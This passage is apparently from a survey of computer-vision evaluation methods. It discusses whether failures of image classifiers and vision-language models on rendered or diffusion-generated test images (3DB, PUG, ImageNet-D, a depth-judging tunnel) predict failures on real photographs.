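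A ranking doesn't show whether a particular failure would occur in reality. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *3DB* with a program that renders objects under many settings and records when a network fails. They made a 3D model of a real studio room and rendered household objects in it at various positions and orientations. For each object, they chose five renderings that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They then rebuilt these scenes in the real room, using a phone app to match the renderings, and photographed them.

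The network was right about both the photograph and the rendering, or wrong about both, in 85% of cases. If its results on the renderings had been unrelated to its results on the photographs, the expected agreement would have been 50%, whatever its accuracy on the photographs, because half of the chosen renderings were successes and half were failures. The higher agreement is good evidence that failures in the simulated room predict failures in the real one. Agreement was higher for objects such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for a hammer and a drill, possibly because metal is harder to render accurately.

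The experiment covered only one network, one room and some of the study's findings. In other renderings, Leclerc and colleagues filled a coffee mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. They also covered objects in animal skin, which lowered accuracy by 90% to 95% on images the network had previously classified correctly. The studio photographs didn't test either effect, so the 85% doesn't directly apply to those results.

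### Position in shapes, rendered animals and photographs

Questions about position have been tested at several levels of realism. One part of *PUG* (2023), a collection of images made with a video-game engine, contains 43,560 pictures of animals in settings such as a desert. In one test, a model had to choose between two captions that differed only in whether they placed the animal on the left or the right. Ten models that match images with captions, including several versions of CLIP, scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, where guessing would score 50%. When there were two animals and the wrong caption swapped their places, the scores were between 53.2% and 56.2%. These models therefore did poorly even on photorealistic images.

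*PUG* also has a staged test that begins with the background, then adds the animal's name and finally its position. Most of the models recognised the backgrounds, so the rendered style alone can't have made the images unintelligible. But the number of captions to choose from rises from 10 for the backgrounds to 320 for the animals and 640 for their positions. A drop in score may therefore be partly due to the larger number of captions, a problem that the two-caption test avoids.

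In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 1,296 images of single shapes on black and tested them on 8,548 questions about COCO photographs. For both shapes and photographs, the models had to choose which of nine sections of the image contained a named object. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on 1,296 questions about photographs, balanced by object category and position. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

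| Model | Shapes, before | Photographs, before | Photographs, after training on shapes | Photographs, after training on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% | 30% | 43% | 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% | 45% | 65% | 64% |
| Molmo | 62% | 37% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% | 39% | 60% | 61% |
| CLIP | 12% | 22% | 22% | 36% |

Before fine-tuning, the four models that answer in text did worse on photographs than on images of shapes. If they had struggled with the shapes mainly because such images were unfamiliar, they should have done better on photographs. However, the photographs were harder in other ways, because they showed seven objects on average and a large object can extend over several sections. There are no human scores on these questions, so it is also unclear how close to 100% a good model could get.

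Training on shapes improved these four models by 13 to 21 points on photographs, so what they learned wasn't specific to coloured shapes. The fine-tuning may have taught them where the section boundaries are, rather than given them a new ability to locate objects. People had often drawn these boundaries differently in the *CIVET* test. About 130 training images were enough for most of the improvement, which is consistent with this explanation. Either way, the models' errors on shapes and photographs seem to have had a common cause.

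CLIP is an exception. After training, it located every shape correctly but did no better on photographs than before, so a perfect score on synthetic images doesn't guarantee success on real ones. Transfer can fail even between two kinds of rendering. Ding's probes for viewing direction extrapolated well for spheres but mostly not for scanned household objects. However, the position code that Cui's team found with images of three coloured squares also corrected some errors on COCO photographs.

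Rizzoli and colleagues also report that training on shapes worked better than training on the full set of 161,086 COCO questions. This comparison means little, because the larger training run damaged most of the models. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, produced only empty answers afterwards. The larger run used the same training settings, although its dataset was more than 100 times as large. The balanced photographs are a fairer comparison, and neither kind of training was consistently better there.

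Whether clutter in synthetic training images improves accuracy on photographs depends on the model. When the researchers added three irrelevant objects to each training image, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on photographs rose from 42% to 54%, but LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 65% to 60%. Molmo did best with five irrelevant objects. The researchers recommend moderate clutter, but the results don't support a general rule.

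A higher score on a benchmark of photographs isn't always evidence of better vision. *PUG* fine-tuned CLIP on about 250,000 rendered scenes with captions. CLIP's average score on ARO, a benchmark of photographs and captions, rose from 57.3% to 65.4%, but its score on the left-right test with one rendered animal rose only from 49.8% to 50.8%. A model can answer some ARO questions without the image, such as whether the horse is eating the grass or the grass is eating the horse.

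### What realistic images cost in control

The most realistic synthetic images often give researchers the least control. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to draw 113 kinds of object in combination with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A typical prompt describes a backpack in a wheat field, and the label is the object named in the prompt. Changing only the background in the prompt may also change the backpack, so a network's failure on one of the images may not be due to the background.

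The synthetic images were easy at first. CLIP recognised the object in about 94% to 96% of them, compared with 75% of ImageNet's photographs, probably because the diffusion model tended to draw typical, prominent examples. To make the test harder, the researchers kept only images that four networks had all misclassified, and 4,835 remained after people had checked them. ResNet-101, which wasn't one of the four, scored 12.6% on these images and 67.7% on ImageNet, so the images are difficult for other networks too. But the drop of 55 points doesn't measure how much an unusual background or material lowers accuracy, because the researchers selected the images for their difficulty.

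Keeping only the images that networks get wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose the diffusion model draws the wrong object in 100 of 10,000 images, and every network correctly names what is there. All 100 count as failures, because the answers don't match the prompt. If all four networks also misname the same 99 of the other 9,900 images, about half of the selected images have wrong labels. Human checking is therefore essential. Zhang and colleagues had 679 online workers check the images, but the workers could accept an image if the object could serve the same purpose as the one in the label. A network could then give a reasonable name for the object and still be marked wrong.

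Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LRR-Bench*, used an object detector to filter out diffusion images whose objects weren't positioned as the prompt specified. This makes the labels more reliable but favours objects that are easy to detect, so the test may overestimate how well VLMs locate objects in general.

A game engine gives more control, and each series of images in the ImageNet part of *PUG* changes one factor at a time. ResNet-50 scored 81.5% on ImageNet photographs, but 29.5% on average when *PUG* varied the background and 13.6% when it varied the light. *PUG* treats these figures as measures of robustness, but comparing them with the ImageNet score doesn't separate the effect of the background or light from the effect of rendering. Comparing models on the same renderings is more informative. Two transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (83.6% and 84.3%) scored 42.0%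 and 26.6% across the backgrounds, though even this difference could partly reflect how well each model handles rendered images.

### Checking whether a result transfers

When a model fails a synthetic test, the first thing to check is whether it recognised the objects in the test images. Leclerc and colleagues checked this by rendering their objects in easy poses on a white background. ResNet-18 recognised the lemon every time and the banana 97% of the time, but the bowl only 17.5% and the mug only 13.4%. In ImageNet photographs, it recognised 84% of bowls and 42% of mugs. They describe the rates as reasonable, and some of their most detailed experiments used the mug. But a network that rarely recognises an object under easy conditions is a poor choice for measuring what makes recognition harder. Moving the camera closer may solve the problem, as it did for one model in MAPS.

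Recognising the objects is necessary but not sufficient. Kong and colleagues tested VLMs on movement and rotation in scenes from the video game Minecraft. The models identified Minecraft objects almost perfectly but scored close to zero on most of the tasks, on a scale from zero for guessing to 100 for all answers correct. The researchers conclude that image style wasn't the main cause. But most of these tasks also required the models to compare several images. In the same study, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 89 when locating an object in a single realistic image, but 34 when locating one in a sequence of three. Part of the failure on movement may therefore come from handling several images at once. The control task should be as similar as possible to the main task, with the same number of images and the same form of answer.

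If the model recognises the objects, the next step is to repeat the test with more realistic images. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) includes a spatial test with 200 flat scenes, 200 three-dimensional scenes and 200 photographs. But the photographs come from another benchmark, so the objects and their arrangement change along with the realism. A better test would keep the positions, questions and possible answers the same, and replace a square first with a cut-out animal and then with a rendered one.

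The effect of the factor matters more than overall accuracy. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of squares on the left and 60% of those on the right. If the figures for rendered animals are 75% and 45%, the new images are harder, but the 30-point difference between left and right remains. If they are 75% and 72%, the original difference was probably specific to the squares, unless the realistic scenes contain a new cue that helps on the right.

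The last step is to look for the same effect in photographs, sorted by a factor the researcher can measure. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, did this for the rule that objects higher in the image are farther away. They took the depth questions from two existing benchmarks, which they describe as using real-world images, and compared the vertical positions of the two objects in each question. In one benchmark, EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the questions, lower in 10.7%, and at almost the same height in the rest.

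They also rendered a tunnel in which objects could be anywhere on the floor, walls or ceiling. Two objects stayed at fixed depths while each moved through 16 positions around the tunnel, so height gave no information about distance. The table compares the two kinds of image. For the tunnel, the score is the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer out of two options.

| Model | Benchmark, farther object higher | Benchmark, farther object lower | Tunnel, farther object higher | Tunnel, farther object lower |
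|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 77.6% | 36.0% |
| Molmo 7B-O | 63.5% | 34.9% | 56.5% | 48.7% |
| RoboRefer 2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 94.8% | 88.0% |

All four models did worse when the farther object was lower, in both synthetic images and photographs. This is strong evidence that rendering doesn't cause the weakness. Only 129 benchmark questions have the farther object lower, but the standard error is about 4 points, far less than the differences of 22 to 32 points. Results in the tunnel predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. Qwen3-VL's scores differed by only 7 points in the tunnel, compared with 32 on the benchmark. Its high scores in the tunnel also suggest that a capable model can judge depth in an unusual scene.

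Min and colleagues also measured how consistently a model's features changed when a question about distance named the two objects in the opposite order. Models with more consistent changes in the tunnel did better on the benchmark questions where the farther object was lower, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 on the two benchmarks. However, most of the models were further-trained versions of the same three, so there were fewer independent cases than models.

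Photographs in which the farther object is lower may, like the photographs of cows on sand, also be unusual in other ways, such as the camera angle, which could make the questions harder. Such differences can't explain the results on the tunnel images, and the photographs confirm that the problem also occurs outside the tunnel. When suitable photographs are too rare, researchers can build the scenes, as Leclerc and colleagues did in their studio.
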